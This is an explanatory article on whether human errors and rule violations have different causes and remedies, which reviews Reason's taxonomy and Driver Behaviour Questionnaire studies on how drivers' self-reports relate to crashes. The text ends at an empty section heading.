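# Do human errors and rule violations have different causes and remedies? The evidence, and how far it applies to AI release decisions

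## What is the difference between an error and a violation?

Researchers who study accidents commonly sort the human failures behind them into errors and violations. An error is an action that fails to do what the person intended, or a plan that fails to reach its goal, without intent to depart from safe practice. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or practice that people regard as necessary for safety, without intent to cause harm. For example, a nurse who picks up the wrong vial makes an error, while one who skips the second check because the ward is busy commits a violation. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, did much to establish the division around 1990, and industry now uses it too. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants*, for instance, used the version from Britain's Health and Safety Executive to identify human failure in 41 of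 55 chemical accidents in South Korea.

The distinction between errors and violations usually comes with advice about prevention. On this view, errors come from limits of skill, attention and information, so an organization should respond with training, better design and better information. Violations come from attitudes, social norms and incentives, so it should try to change those. This matters to any organization with a limited safety budget, such as a hospital, an airline or a company deciding whether to release an AI model, because if the advice is right, training will do little to prevent violations.

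### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason (1990), as quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, defined an error as a failure to achieve the intended result of a planned mental or physical action, unless chance caused the failure. *Error Messages*, Darby's (2014) review of Reason's book *A Life in Error* (2013), repeats his examples of the role of chance. A pedestrian struck down by falling space debris has failed to cross the street but has made no error. A golfer whose sliced ball bounces off a tree onto the green has reached the goal, but nobody would call the stroke correct.

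An error can lie in how someone carries out a plan or in the plan itself. A slip is an action carried out wrongly. In the early 1970s, for example, Reason was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. A lapse is a failure of memory or attention, such as a fitter forgetting to replace a gasket. Reason uses the term "mistake" for an action that follows a wrong plan correctly, as when a control-room operator misreads a pattern of alarms and then carries out the wrong correction exactly as intended. People usually notice a slip soon after making it, but a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, and even afterwards people may disagree about whether it was one.

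Reason matched these types to three levels of performance that the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had described. Slips belong to the skill-based level, where people act from habit with little conscious control. Mistakes occur at the rule-based and knowledge-based levels, and only after a person knows there is a problem to solve. In a rule-based mistake, the person applies a ready-made solution that does not fit the case. Knowledge-based mistakes occur when no such solution exists and the person has to work one out.

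An error is a failure by the standard of the person's own goal, and a violation is a departure from a standard of safe practice, so one act can be both, and an act that breaks a rule can succeed. Reason gives the example of the Piper Alpha oil platform in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution* (2008). After the first explosion in July 1988, the emergency procedure sent workers to the galley, which was in the path of the later fireball, and most of those who complied died. Divers who ignored the instruction and climbed down to the bottom of the platform survived. Reason calls the divers' action a "correct violation" and the other workers' action "mistaken compliance".

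### How violations entered the field

Until the mid-1980s, Reason and others in the field mostly explained failure by information processing, meaning how a person takes in, stores and acts on information, and where attention or memory runs out. This approach works well for the teapot example but worked badly for the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986.

The Chernobyl operators were testing a voltage generator, a safety device meant to cover the two or three minutes between a loss of outside power and the start of the standby diesel generators. Early in the test, an operator let the reactor's power fall too low, which was a slip. The crew then continued, shutting down successive safety systems so that visiting engineers could repeat the test. In *Bending The Rules*, Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues (2016) count seven human actions that led directly to the accident, five of them deliberate deviations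 from written rules and instructions. Limits of attention or memory don't explain why people continue doing something they know the rules forbid. Reason concluded, in a passage that Darby quotes, that the field now had to include "motivational, social and institutional factors".

He also contrasted how errors and violations arise. Errors arise when mental processes are under-specified, because an intention leaves out some detail and habit fills it in wrongly. Violations can arise when the rules are over-specified. After each accident somebody adds a prohibition, which narrows the range of permitted actions until eventually the job requires an action that the rules no longer allow.

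Chernobyl persuaded Reason to separate violations from errors, but some of the operators' actions there were both violations and mistakes. Reason's chapter classes most of the late actions as "misventions", his word for mistaken circumventions, because the operators broke the rules in apparent ignorance of the reactor's basic physics. In at least one other action, disconnecting the emergency core cooling system, they were following a bad test plan.

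### The kinds of violation

A routine violation is a way of breaking a rule that has become normal in a group. Reason compares it to the muddy tracks across a city park, made where people prefer to walk rather than where the landscape architect intended. Routine violations require only a clumsy procedure and a setting where nobody punishes departures from it or rewards compliance.

An optimizing violation serves a goal other than the task, usually excitement or relief from boredom. Ships' officers have steered close to oncoming vessels to show off their ship-handling skills, and Reason says this contributed to several collisions.

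A situational violation comes from conditions that make a rule hard or impossible to follow. British Rail prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But some couplings were too short to connect except when the wagons met and the buffers compressed. Shunters had to break the rule to connect these wagons, and some died between the buffers every year.

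Exceptional violations happen in rare circumstances, often emergencies. For example, a pipeline inspector sees his colleague collapse in a pit full of hydrogen sulphide and jumps in after him, against all his training. The accident-analysis scheme in *Human factor associations with safety events in radiation therapy* defines the term differently, without reference to emergencies, as a violation that colleagues do not commit and leaders do not condone.

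Unintended violations and sabotage should be distinguished from all of these. In an unintended violation, a person breaks a rule without knowing of it or without noticing the breach. Hudson and colleagues admit that this is not strictly a violation, since their definition requires a deliberate act, and that without the rule it would count as an error. They keep the category because an organization has to prevent such breaches anyway. In sabotage, the person intends the damage as well as the breach. Hudson and colleagues leave sabotage out of their discussion, and Reason mostly does too.

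A violation can change from one kind to another over time. A shunter who first breaks a rule out of necessity may find the forbidden way easier and keep using it. Hudson and colleagues say that such routine violations can become automatic and unconscious. The habit is then hard to call deliberate, because it has moved to the skill-based level, where slips occur.

The variety of violations also weakens the claim that they come from attitudes. Attitudes explain the officer showing off his ship but not the shunter. Reason says that attitudes and beliefs are only half the problem, and that bad procedures are the other half "or more". His evidence supports that proportion only loosely. He traces nearly 70 per cent of human performance problems in the nuclear industry to bad procedures, but this figure covers errors as well as violations. His earlier paper, *The contribution of latent human failures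 to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), gives a lower figure. It reports an analysis of 180 nuclear events by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in which deficient procedures or documentation made up 43 per cent of human performance problems and failure to follow procedures 16 per cent.

### One red light

Suppose a driver passes a red light without seeing it because she is watching a cyclist. She means to stop at red lights, as she always does. Her plan was sound but she failed to carry it out, so this is a slip.

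Or the driver may have seen the light and meant to stop, but misjudged the stopping distance in the rain. He braked as he planned to, but the plan was inadequate. This is a mistake, and in Rasmussen's terms a rule-based one, because he applied a rule of thumb that works on dry roads.

A driver who saw a red light and could have stopped, but drove through because she was in a hurry, has committed a violation. The kind of violation depends on facts a bystander could not see. It is routine if everyone on that road runs the light at six in the morning, situational if her employer's delivery schedule leaves no time to stop at red lights, and exceptional if she has a bleeding passenger.

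Finally, the driver may not have known that the rule applied. A visitor from a place that allows right turns on red makes one in a city that forbids them. He meant to turn but not to break a rule, so the violation is unintended. Classified by cause, it belongs with the errors because he lacked information, and a sign alone might have prevented it.

A camera at the junction would record the same offence whether or not the driver meant to commit it. De Winter, Dodou and Stanton (2015), in *A quarter of a century of the DBQ*, point to police data that probably reflect this. Recorded speeding declines with age, but recorded sign and signal offences stay about level after 30. The researchers think older drivers often commit sign and signal offences unintentionally, because their eyesight and ability to divide attention have weakened. This is plausible, but the records don't include drivers' intent,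 so they can't confirm it.

Running a red light can also involve both a violation and an error. A driver who is late for work may decide to beat the amber and misjudge the distance. Hudson and colleagues regard this combination as the typical route to disaster. The violation uses up the safety margin that would have absorbed an ordinary error, often somebody else's. If an accident would not have happened without both, preventing either one would have prevented it.

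### Patterns, causes and remedies

Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) tested the distinction in *Errors and violations on the roads*. They found that drivers' reports of errors and violations formed separate statistical factors, meaning groups of answers that rise and fall together. They called this consistent with different psychological mechanisms, and wrote tentatively that errors and violations "may have different psychological origins and demand different modes of remediation". Summarizing the argument 25 years later, de Winter and colleagues stated more firmly that the two have different pathways and therefore different remedies. The argument contains three claims, each of which could be true even if the next is false: reports of errors and violations form separate factors, the two have different psychological origins, and they need different remedies.

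- The pattern claim: errors and violations vary separately, so that knowing how many errors a person makes says little about how often that person breaks rules.
- The cause claim: what produces errors differs from what produces violations.
- The remedy claim: what reduces errors does little for violations, and the reverse.

To support the pattern claim, researchers need many people, many listed acts, and a measure of how the acts correlate. That evidence cannot settle the cause claim, because factor analysis works on differences between people, and a cause that affects everyone equally produces none. Let a driver's number of errors be *T* + *a* and number of violations be *T* + *b*, where *T* is the effect of time pressure, *a* the driver's inattentiveness and *b* the driver's taste for risk. If *T* is the same for every driver in the sample and *a* and *b* are unrelated, errors and violations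 will be uncorrelated across drivers, and an analyst will find two separate factors. Yet time pressure contributes to both, and reducing it would reduce both.

This is close to how Reason thought workplaces function. His 1990 paper on latent failures describes a "many-to-many mapping" from management failings to states such as undue time pressure, each of which can lead to many kinds of unsafe act. Separate patterns might also come partly from how people answer questions. Reason and his co-authors noted in their driver survey that women, who reported more harmless lapses than men, might just be more honest.

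Showing that errors and violations have different causes requires studies that test the same possible causes against both, and preferably studies that change a cause and measure the effect. Much of the research covers only one of the two. In a study of 182 North Sea oil workers, reported by Reason and by Hudson and colleagues, four factors explained 64 per cent of the variation in violating: expecting to have to bend the rules, feeling competent enough to do so, seeing opportunities for short cuts, and poor planning of the work. Supervision and punishment explained 20 per cent, and adding them to the four factors raised the total only to 67 per cent. But the model predicted only violations, so it cannot show that errors have different causes. One of the predictors, expectation, is also close to the outcome itself, because Reason's chapter defines it as a person's own estimate of how likely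 they are to behave in some specified way, such as violating.

Errors and violations can share a remedy even if their causes differ. A car that brakes by itself at red lights stops both the driver who was looking elsewhere and the driver in a hurry. One measure can also act on two causes. Hudson and colleagues recommend good work planning against slips, and poor planning is one of the four predictors of violation. Some causes cannot practically be changed. Reason remarks that blaming young men's violations on testosterone is of little use, because no socially acceptable treatment exists. He prefers to write procedures that are workable, correct and available, so that complying is easier than violating, and he doubts that stiffer penalties achieve much. His remedy relies on design and information, which the usual advice prescribes for errors.

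Testing the claim that errors and violations need different remedies takes at least four results: the effects of an error remedy on errors and on violations, and the effects of a violation remedy on each. A study that measures only whether a campaign reduces speeding provides one of the four. It would miss evidence against the claim if the campaign also made drivers more attentive and cut their lapses by as much. In the red-light example, researchers would have to make the signals easier to see at some junctions, work on drivers' attitudes or incentives at others, and leave a third set alone, then count missed signals and deliberate crossings separately at all of them. The camera could not tell the two apart, and whether trained people can do so reliably is disputed.

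## Do drivers' errors and violations form separate patterns?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from one questionnaire, the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), which Reason and his colleagues at Manchester developed in the late 1980s. It is probably now the most widely used questionnaire in driving research. The original version lists 50 things that drivers do wrong, and drivers rate how often they do each one on a six-point scale from "never" to "nearly all the time". One item, setting out for one place and "waking up" on the road to another, is a lapse. Failing to notice pedestrians crossing when turning into a side street is an error, and crossing a junction while knowing that the lights have turned red is a violation.

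The word "knowing" limits that last item to deliberate crossings. The researchers therefore wrote the distinction between errors and violations into the items, so showing that drivers understand it would prove little. The useful question is whether the drivers who report many errors also report many violations.

DBQ researchers usually use "error" only for misjudgements and failures of observation that could hurt somebody. They count lapses separately, although lapses are also errors in Reason's general sense.

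### How factor analysis groups the answers

Factor analysis summarizes the correlations between the answers to each pair of items, and fifty items make 1,225 pairs. Suppose drivers who often speed on motorways also tend to speed in residential streets and race other cars away from traffic lights, but forget where they parked no more often than other drivers. An analyst would infer one factor behind the answers about speeding and racing, and another behind those about parking. An item's "loading" on a factor is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how closely the answers to that item follow the factor.

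Researchers using factor analysis must judge how many factors to keep and what to call them. In an exploratory analysis, they look at which items go together and then decide how many groups to keep. In a confirmatory analysis, they assign the items to factors beforehand and check how closely that arrangement reproduces the correlations between items. Two researchers can therefore report different numbers of factors from similar answers without either having made a mistake.

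### The 1990 study and its replications

Reason and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 520 drivers. They had written five kinds of items (slips, lapses, mistakes, unintended violations and deliberate violations), but the answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Mattsson (2015) points out in *The measurement invariance of the Driver Behavior Questionnaire* that these groups came from the data, not from the theory behind the questionnaire. The answers supported the distinction between deliberate violations and everything else, but not some of Reason's finer distinctions.

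Violation scores declined with age, but error scores did not. Men of all ages reported more violations than women, while women reported more harmless lapses. This is some evidence that the DBQ measures more than a general tendency to drive badly, since a single tendency should fall with age on every scale or on none.

Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, surveyed more than 1,600 drivers and found the same three groups. The drivers' answers were reliable over time. Older drivers reported fewer violations, with a fairly strong correlation of −.44. Drivers who reported more violations had more accidents, whereas reported errors and lapses did not predict accidents. This made the distinction look useful, because it suggested that road-safety campaigns should concentrate on violations. Later reviews that pooled many studies weakened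 that case, because they found small correlations with self-reported accidents for both errors and violations.

The Manchester researchers also found that drivers who committed one type of violation were more likely to commit others (Meadows and Stradling, *Are women better drivers than men?*, 2000). When they divided drivers into high, medium and low violators, about 40 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women were in the high group. But age and sex are a poor guide to any particular driver, since about 20 per cent of young men were low violators and about 10 per cent of women over 35 were high violators.

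*Aberrant driving behaviour* (Blockley and Hartley, 1995), the first replication outside Britain, surveyed 61 men and 74 women in Western Australia and only partly reproduced the British results. It also found three factors: general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations. Violations were still separate, but the errors had divided differently. Age no longer distinguished errors from violations, because young drivers reported more dangerous errors and more dangerous violations than older drivers. Sex still did, with women reporting more dangerous errors and men more dangerous violations.

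Meadows and Stradling count this study as a successful replication of the three types. Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues (2006), in *Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours*, cite it as a failure to find the same three factors. Both descriptions are fair, because the study reproduced the split between errors and violations but not the way errors divide among themselves. Blockley and Hartley attributed most of the differences from the British results to the mix of ages and sexes in their sample. The sample had only 135 drivers, so chance could also explain some of the differences. Their finding on age is still a reason not to treat "violations decline with age, errors do not" as a general rule.

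### Two, three or four factors?

Later researchers changed the questionnaire as well as the analysis. In 1997 Lawton and colleagues divided violations into ordinary ones, such as speeding, and aggressive ones, such as chasing another driver in anger. The resulting 28-item version has eight errors, eight lapses, nine ordinary violations and three aggressive violations. Other versions range from nine items to more than a hundred, and Mattsson found published solutions with between one and seven factors. The DBQ has no official scoring system, so most researchers run their own analysis and score the answers accordingly. Af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline concluded from this variety that the DBQ may be less uniform than people often claim (*The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, 2011).

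De Winter and colleagues argue for two factors, errors and violations, because this solution is the easiest to interpret and the most likely to hold in other samples. A three-year follow-up of drivers by Özkan and colleagues supports this. They compared solutions with two to six factors and found the two-factor one the most stable. The argument for more factors is that they usually describe drivers' answers better. *Dimensions of aberrant driving behaviour and their relation to crash involvement* (Sullman, Stephens and Taylor, 2019) found broad support for four factors among 860 drivers in New Zealand. Rosli (2024) found three among Malaysian drivers: violations, errors and lapses.

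Özkan and colleagues compared 242 drivers from each of six countries (Britain, Finland, Greece, Iran, the Netherlands and Turkey), matched for age and sex. They left out lapses and tested a model with three factors: errors, ordinary violations and aggressive violations. The model fitted only partly, and it fitted worse in Finland, Greece, Iran and Turkey than in Britain and the Netherlands. The ordinary violations factor was much the same in all six countries and the errors factor was fairly similar, but the aggressive violations factor was not very similar.

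Mattsson tested whether the same items measure the same thing in different groups. He compared models with two, three and four factors on 1,051 Finnish and 816 Irish drivers aged 18 to 25. Four factors fitted best in both countries, but only after he adjusted the model to suit the data, and two of the factors differed in nature between the countries. He concluded that researchers should be wary of comparing groups by their DBQ scores. If he is right, even simple findings such as "men commit more violations" need a check that men and women interpret the items alike.

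The problem may be less serious than it appears. The Finnish drivers came from the licence register, while the Irish ones were college students and visitors to online forums, many of them about cars, so recruitment may explain some of the differences. Mattsson had also reported in 2012 that the structure of the DBQ differed between groups of drivers, but de Winter (2013), in *Small sample sizes, overextraction, and unrealistic expectations*, replied that the samples were too small and that Mattsson had extracted too many factors. In de Winter's own analysis, male and female novice drivers showed highly similar patterns.

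The dispute over the number of factors matters less for the distinction between errors and violations than it might seem. Researchers who find three factors have usually divided errors into dangerous errors and lapses, and those who find four have divided violations as well. They seldom find a factor that mixes errors with violations, and Özkan and colleagues describe the split between the two as the most stable feature of DBQ studies. Errors and violations can still be correlated, though, just as height and weight are different measurements but taller people tend to be heavier.

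A recent Spanish study illustrates the problem. In *Updating the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)*, Sánchez-López, Fernández-Berrocal and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,292 drivers aged 18 to 79, using the 28 items and two new ones about mobile phones. They judged each model partly by the comparative fit index (CFI), which is closer to 1 when the model better reproduces the correlations between items. By a common convention, .90 is adequate and .95 excellent. The four-factor model scored .98 and the two-factor model .97, but a one-factor model, in which errors, lapses and violations are all signs of the same thing, still scored .96.

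The four-factor model fit better than the one-factor model by a statistical test. In a sample this large there is little doubt that the difference is real, but it is not very big. The Spanish results on age were closer to those of 1990. Ordinary violations rose until about age 23 and then declined, whereas errors and lapses had no significant relationship with age. The results on sex fit less well, because men reported slightly more errors than women as well as more violations.

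### Drivers who report errors also report violations

Across studies, the correlation between reported errors and reported violations ranges from about .3 to about .7. Rowe, Roman and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring errors and violations on the road*, call a relationship of this size unexpected if errors and violations come from separate psychological processes. The range is also a problem for the usual claim that errors and violations form separate patterns, because a driver's error score predicts that driver's violations only weakly at .3 but fairly well at .7.

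The model of time pressure used earlier shows how much overlap these figures imply. A driver's errors were *T* + *a* and violations *T* + *b*, and the two were uncorrelated because *T* was the same for everyone. Now let *T* stand for anything that affects both scores, and let it differ between drivers. If *T*, *a* and *b* are unrelated to one another, and *a* and *b* vary equally, the correlation between errors and violations is

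*r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*a*))

On these assumptions, the correlation is the share of the variation in each score that comes from the common part. A correlation of .3 means that 30 per cent of the differences between drivers in either score come from something that affects both, and .7 means that 70 per cent do.

The true overlap could be larger than the observed one, because drivers answer inconsistently and random inconsistency pulls a correlation towards zero. Sánchez-López and colleagues had 134 of their drivers repeat the questionnaire after four weeks. Agreement between the two occasions was .83 for ordinary violations but only .58 for errors. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two reliabilities, about .69, so an observed correlation of .5 would become about .72. The true overlap could also be smaller than the observed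 one if some people tick higher numbers than others, whatever the question.

Rowe and colleagues suggest several reasons for the correlation. People who drive more have more chances to commit both errors and violations. Some people may also have traits that lead to both. In hyperactivity, for example, inattention might produce errors while impulsiveness produces violations, and an earlier study of children's minor injuries had linked hyperactivity with both errors and risk-taking. The way people tend to answer questionnaires probably contributes as well.

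### One general factor and four specific ones

To separate what errors and violations share from what distinguishes them, Rowe and colleagues used a bifactor model. Each item in such a model loads on a general factor, which covers the whole questionnaire, and also on one specific factor, which covers only items of its own kind. For item *i*,

answer*ᵢ* = *gᵢG* + *sᵢS* + *eᵢ*

where *G* is the driver's position on the general factor, *S* the position on the relevant specific factor, *gᵢ* and *sᵢ* the two loadings, and *eᵢ* whatever is peculiar to that item. The model treats *G* and *S* as unrelated. If errors and violations had nothing in common, the loadings on *G* would be close to zero for one kind or the other. If they were the same thing, the specific loadings would be close to zero.

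The data came from Cohort II, a British government study of new drivers. The study sampled 128,000 people who took the practical driving test between 2001 and 2005, and about a third of them replied to the first questionnaire. Rowe and colleagues analysed answers from 12,012 who had passed and completed a 27-item DBQ at least once, at 6, 12, 24 or 36 months. Most were under 20, and 63 per cent were women.

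At six months, a model with only one factor had a CFI of .76, well below the conventional threshold of .90. A model with two correlated factors, errors and violations, reached .83. Four correlated factors, with slips separate from errors and aggressive violations separate from ordinary ones, reached .90. Adding a general factor to these four raised the CFI to .92, and allowing the two kinds of violation to correlate raised it to .94. The models ranked in the same order at later dates. The one-factor model fit much worse here than in Spain, but the Spanish study used a different estimation method, so the figures are not directly comparable. Models with more factors have more freedom to fit the data, so some improvement was inevitable, but the Tucker-Lewis index, which penalizes extra complexity, also rose, from .89 for the four correlated factors to .93 for the best model.

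The loadings are more informative than the fit. These are some of them at six months:

| Item | Kind | Loading on general factor | Loading on specific factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving too close to the car in front to be able to stop | Ordinary violation | .56 | .21 |
| Crossing a junction knowing the lights have turned | Ordinary violation | .47 | .23 |
| Disregarding the speed limit on a motorway | Ordinary violation | .39 | .56 |
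| Showing hostility to a driver who has angered you | Aggressive violation | .34 | .72 |
| Nearly hitting the car in front while queuing to turn left | Error | .55 | .07 |
| Failing to notice people crossing a side street | Error | .53 | .15 |
| Misreading signs and leaving a roundabout by the wrong exit | Slip | .39 | .49 |

All 27 items loaded on the general factor, and the highest-loading item was a violation, driving too close. Running a red light also loaded about twice as strongly on the general factor as on the specific factor for ordinary violations, which consisted mainly of speeding and racing away from the lights. So in these answers, drivers who deliberately run red lights resemble those who fail to see pedestrians at least as much as they resemble those who speed on motorways.

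Errors were the least distinct pattern. Only three of the eight error items loaded significantly on the errors factor at all four dates: missing a give-way sign, nearly hitting a cyclist when turning left, and overtaking without noticing that the other driver was signalling. Most of the variation that the dangerous errors shared with one another was also shared with violations. The clearest separate groups were anger, speeding and getting lost. These results support the original distinction less than the good fit of the four-factor model suggests, but they come from new drivers. Experienced drivers' errors may have different sources, since fewer should come from lack of practice.

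### Which factor goes with crashes?

Rowe and colleagues then checked which factors predicted crashes on public roads in the first six months. For this they used a 12-item version of the DBQ with three items for each specific factor. About 13 per cent of the drivers reported at least one crash. The results are odds ratios, which give the change in the odds of a crash for each standard deviation by which a driver's score rises. In a model with all five factors, which also adjusted for age, sex and mileage, they were:

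| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| General | 1.21 | (misprinted) |
| Ordinary violations | 1.15 | 1.06 to 1.26 |
| Aggressive violations | 1.04 | 0.96 to 1.12 |
| Slips | 1.01 | 0.92 to 1.10 |
| Errors | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.99 |

The published interval for the general factor, 1.09 to 1.11, must be a misprint because it does not contain the estimate of 1.21, but the result was significant at the .001 level. The effect is modest. A score one standard deviation higher on the general factor would raise a driver's chance of a crash from 13 per cent to about 15 per cent.

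This partly supports Parker and colleagues, since ordinary violations still predict crashes after controlling for the general factor, though less strongly than when analysed alone (odds ratio 1.28). The label "ordinary violations" is also broader than what the factor measures. In the 12-item version, it is based on two items about speeding and one about racing away from traffic lights, so its link with crashes may be specific to speed.

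The odds ratio of 0.91 for errors applies to what remains of the error score once the general factor and the other specific factors are held constant, so it does not mean that errors make driving safer. The same error items also load on the general factor, and drivers who score high on that factor have more crashes. Rowe and colleagues suggest that cautious people may commit or remember more errors, while their caution elsewhere protects them, but they had no data to test this.

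The five figures are also approximate, because the scores behind them don't fully separate the factors. The bifactor model treats the general factor and slips as unrelated, but the scores that Rowe and colleagues calculated for individual drivers on these two factors correlated at .55. Some of the effect of one factor may therefore appear under another.

### What could the general factor be?

The general factor might reflect how drivers answer questionnaires. A driver who readily admits faults, or who avoids the lowest ratings on any scale, would score higher on all 27 items. Rowe and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation because the general factor predicted crashes. But drivers reported their own crashes in the same survey, and someone who readily admits to tailgating may also readily admit to a crash. Crash data from police or company records would make the argument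 much stronger.

Mileage explains little of it. The general factor's correlation with drivers' reported mileage was only .12, half that of ordinary violations, and the crash analysis adjusted for mileage anyway.

A real tendency to drive badly is more plausible. Men, younger drivers and those with higher mileage scored higher on both the general factor and ordinary violations. This pattern would arise if the same drivers were both inattentive and impulsive, if unskilled drivers both misjudged distances and underestimated the danger of following closely, or if some drivers were under more time pressure than others.

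Some items may also be hard to classify. The DBQ counts failing to check the mirror before pulling out as an error, but some drivers forget to check and others can't be bothered. Driving too close counts as an ordinary violation, though a new driver may not know what distance is safe. If people use the same item to report both kinds of behaviour, errors and violations will correlate even when their causes are separate. A flaw in the questionnaire would then explain some of the general factor.

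These explanations have different consequences for prevention. Rowe and colleagues suggest that skills training might lower the general factor, while the specific violations factor might respond only to work on attitudes or to enforcement. Part of the traditional advice would then still hold, but tailgating and running red lights would be largely among the behaviours that training can improve. They did not test any training, however, and if the general factor mostly reflects how people answer questionnaires, there would be no driving behaviour behind it for training to change.

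## Can questionnaire answers be trusted to predict what drivers do?

Most DBQ research on accidents, including the work of Rowe and colleagues on the general factor, relies on accidents that the drivers themselves reported. If some drivers admit to more than others, their answers about driving and about accidents will correlate even if the driving they describe has no effect on accidents. Psychologists call this common method variance, meaning correlation that comes from measuring two things in the same way, such as by the same person's self-report. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing the answers with something the driver did not report, such as police records or the measured speed of the car.

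In 2010 Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou published a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They found that self-reported accidents correlated .13 with violation scores and .10 with error scores. De Winter and colleagues updated this in 2015 and added comparisons with recorded accidents and recorded speed:

| DBQ scores compared with | Violations | Errors | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
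| Accidents that drivers reported | .13 | .09 | 67 and 56 |
| Accidents on record | .04 | −.03 | 7 and 4 |
| Speed on record | .24 | −.08 | 20 and 16 |

The figures for reported accidents come from more than 57,000 drivers, so there is little doubt that the correlations exist, but they are small. A correlation of .13 means that violation scores account for less than 2 per cent of the variation between drivers in reported accidents. The correlation for errors is .09, so violation scores predict accidents only slightly better. The difference was clearer when de Winter and colleagues used both scores together, along with age, sex and mileage, to predict accidents among 975 new drivers. The two scores correlated at .52 in this sample. Violations still had a clear effect, but errors had only a marginal one, which disappeared when the researchers used ranks instead of raw scores.

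### Accidents on record

Anders af Wåhlberg argues that the DBQ mostly predicts what people are willing to report. He and two colleagues tested the questionnaire on four groups of drivers in *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*. DBQ scores predicted the accidents that drivers reported but not those on record. The correlation between violations and recorded accidents was .08 among 291 older drivers, .10 and −.01 in two groups of bus drivers, and .02 among 115 other professional drivers. In a later paper, which de Winter and colleagues quote, he accepted that a true link might exist but thought it "too small to be of any practical or theoretical significance".

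De Winter and colleagues found only three other studies that used recorded accidents, and their results conflict. Among 265 drivers of three-wheeled vehicles, violations had a correlation of .22 with police-recorded crashes. Among 101 drivers with an average age of 80, the correlation was −.18. The third study followed 651 motorcyclists, of whom only 24 had a police-reported crash. Riders who reported doing stunts had more crashes, but those who reported speeding did not.

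The average of .04 weights these samples equally. Together they contain fewer than 1,800 people, so chance alone could move the average by about .05 in either direction. The true figure could be zero or close to .09.

*The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as accident predictor* (af Wåhlberg, Barraclough and Freeman, 2015) is a re-analysis that covered many unpublished results as well as published ones. Effects were much larger in studies that used self-reported accidents than in studies that used records. Correlations also shrank when researchers allowed for how much people drive, since driving more gives people more chances both to break rules and to crash. Af Wåhlberg and his colleagues concluded that the true correlation between violations and accidents is probably below .07.

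They also suspected that larger effects are more likely to be published. The evidence for this is weaker, because the difference between published and unpublished effects was not statistically significant, and de Winter and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in their own test. The gap between reported and recorded accidents is harder to dismiss. But the records are also flawed, because police never hear of many accidents, and missing accidents would weaken a real correlation.

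### Two surveys of the same drivers

In *Real or Imagined?* (2014), Barraclough, af Wåhlberg and colleagues looked for common method variance more directly. They gave 214 motorists in Queensland the same questionnaire twice, two months apart. It included a 20-item DBQ, questions about crashes and fines, and five items measuring social desirability, the wish to make a good impression. Such items ask about extreme moral standards, so a driver who claims to meet all of them is probably exaggerating.

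Drivers who scored high on social desirability reported fewer violations and errors, with correlations of about −.3 to −.4 in the first survey, but they did not report significantly fewer crashes. A bias can create a correlation between two answers only if it affects both, so social desirability could not explain the link between DBQ scores and reported crashes. Controlling for it changed almost nothing.

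The researchers also looked for temporary influences, such as a driver's mood or the wish to seem consistent within one questionnaire. These should inflate correlations between answers from the same survey more than those between answers given two months apart. Correlations were about 20 per cent stronger within a survey than between surveys, and for DBQ scores and recent crashes the researchers put the difference at 41 per cent. The 41 per cent figure is less damaging than it sounds, because it compares squared correlations, and the correlations themselves averaged only about .08 within surveys and .06 between them. With 214 drivers, neither can be distinguished from zero.

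Drivers in this study reported their crashes over the past three years twice, two months apart. The two sets of reports correlated only .72, although they covered almost the same period. Self-reported crashes are therefore an unreliable standard, even if the reports are unbiased.

Drivers who reported more errors also tended to report more violations. Correlations between error scores and the two kinds of violation score ranged from .35 to .58 within a survey, and from .25 to .44 when the errors came from one survey and the violations from the other. So temporary influences on drivers' answers probably explain some of the overlap, but not most of it. A permanent habit of ticking high or low numbers could still contribute, because it would affect both surveys.

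### Why rare events cap the correlation

De Winter and colleagues reply that any correlation with accidents has to be small, because accidents are rare and depend heavily on luck. In a given year, most dangerous drivers don't crash and some careful drivers do, so even a perfect measure of how dangerous each driver is would predict accidents poorly.

The size of this effect follows from a simple model. Let *λ* be a driver's accident liability, meaning the number of accidents we would expect that driver to have during the survey period. Let *N* be the number the driver actually has, and let *m* be the average across all drivers. If accidents strike at random at each driver's own rate, *N* follows a Poisson distribution around *λ*, and the variation between drivers is

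Var(*N*) = *m* + Var(*λ*)

The first term is luck and the second is real differences between drivers. Luck is unrelated to liability, so the covariance of *N* and *λ* is just Var(*λ*). Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the highest correlation that any predictor of liability could reach:

*r*ₘₐₓ = √( Var(*λ*) / (*m* + Var(*λ*)) )

De Winter and colleagues assumed that liability follows an exponential distribution, with many safe drivers and a few very dangerous ones. The variance of an exponential distribution is the square of its mean, so Var(*λ*) = *m*². The formula then simplifies to

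*r*ₘₐₓ = √( *m* / (*m* + *k*) ), with *k* = 1

Drivers typically report about 0.5 accidents each over three years, which gives √(0.5 / 1.5), or .58. Official records typically show about 0.16 per driver over the same period, which gives √(0.16 / 1.16), or .37. A simulation of five million drivers matched the formula.

The cap depends on how much drivers differ in liability. If liability were spread evenly between zero and twice the average, *k* would be 3, and the cap at 0.5 accidents per driver would fall from .58 to .38. If drivers were nearly alike, the cap could be as low as .14. As a rough check, the 975 new drivers in the sample averaged 0.72 accidents over four surveys, and 56 per cent reported none. An exponential distribution of liability (*k* = 1) implies 58 per cent with none, and an even spread implies 53 per cent, so *k* = 1 is a reasonable assumption, though it sets the cap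 slightly high.

### How much the cap explains

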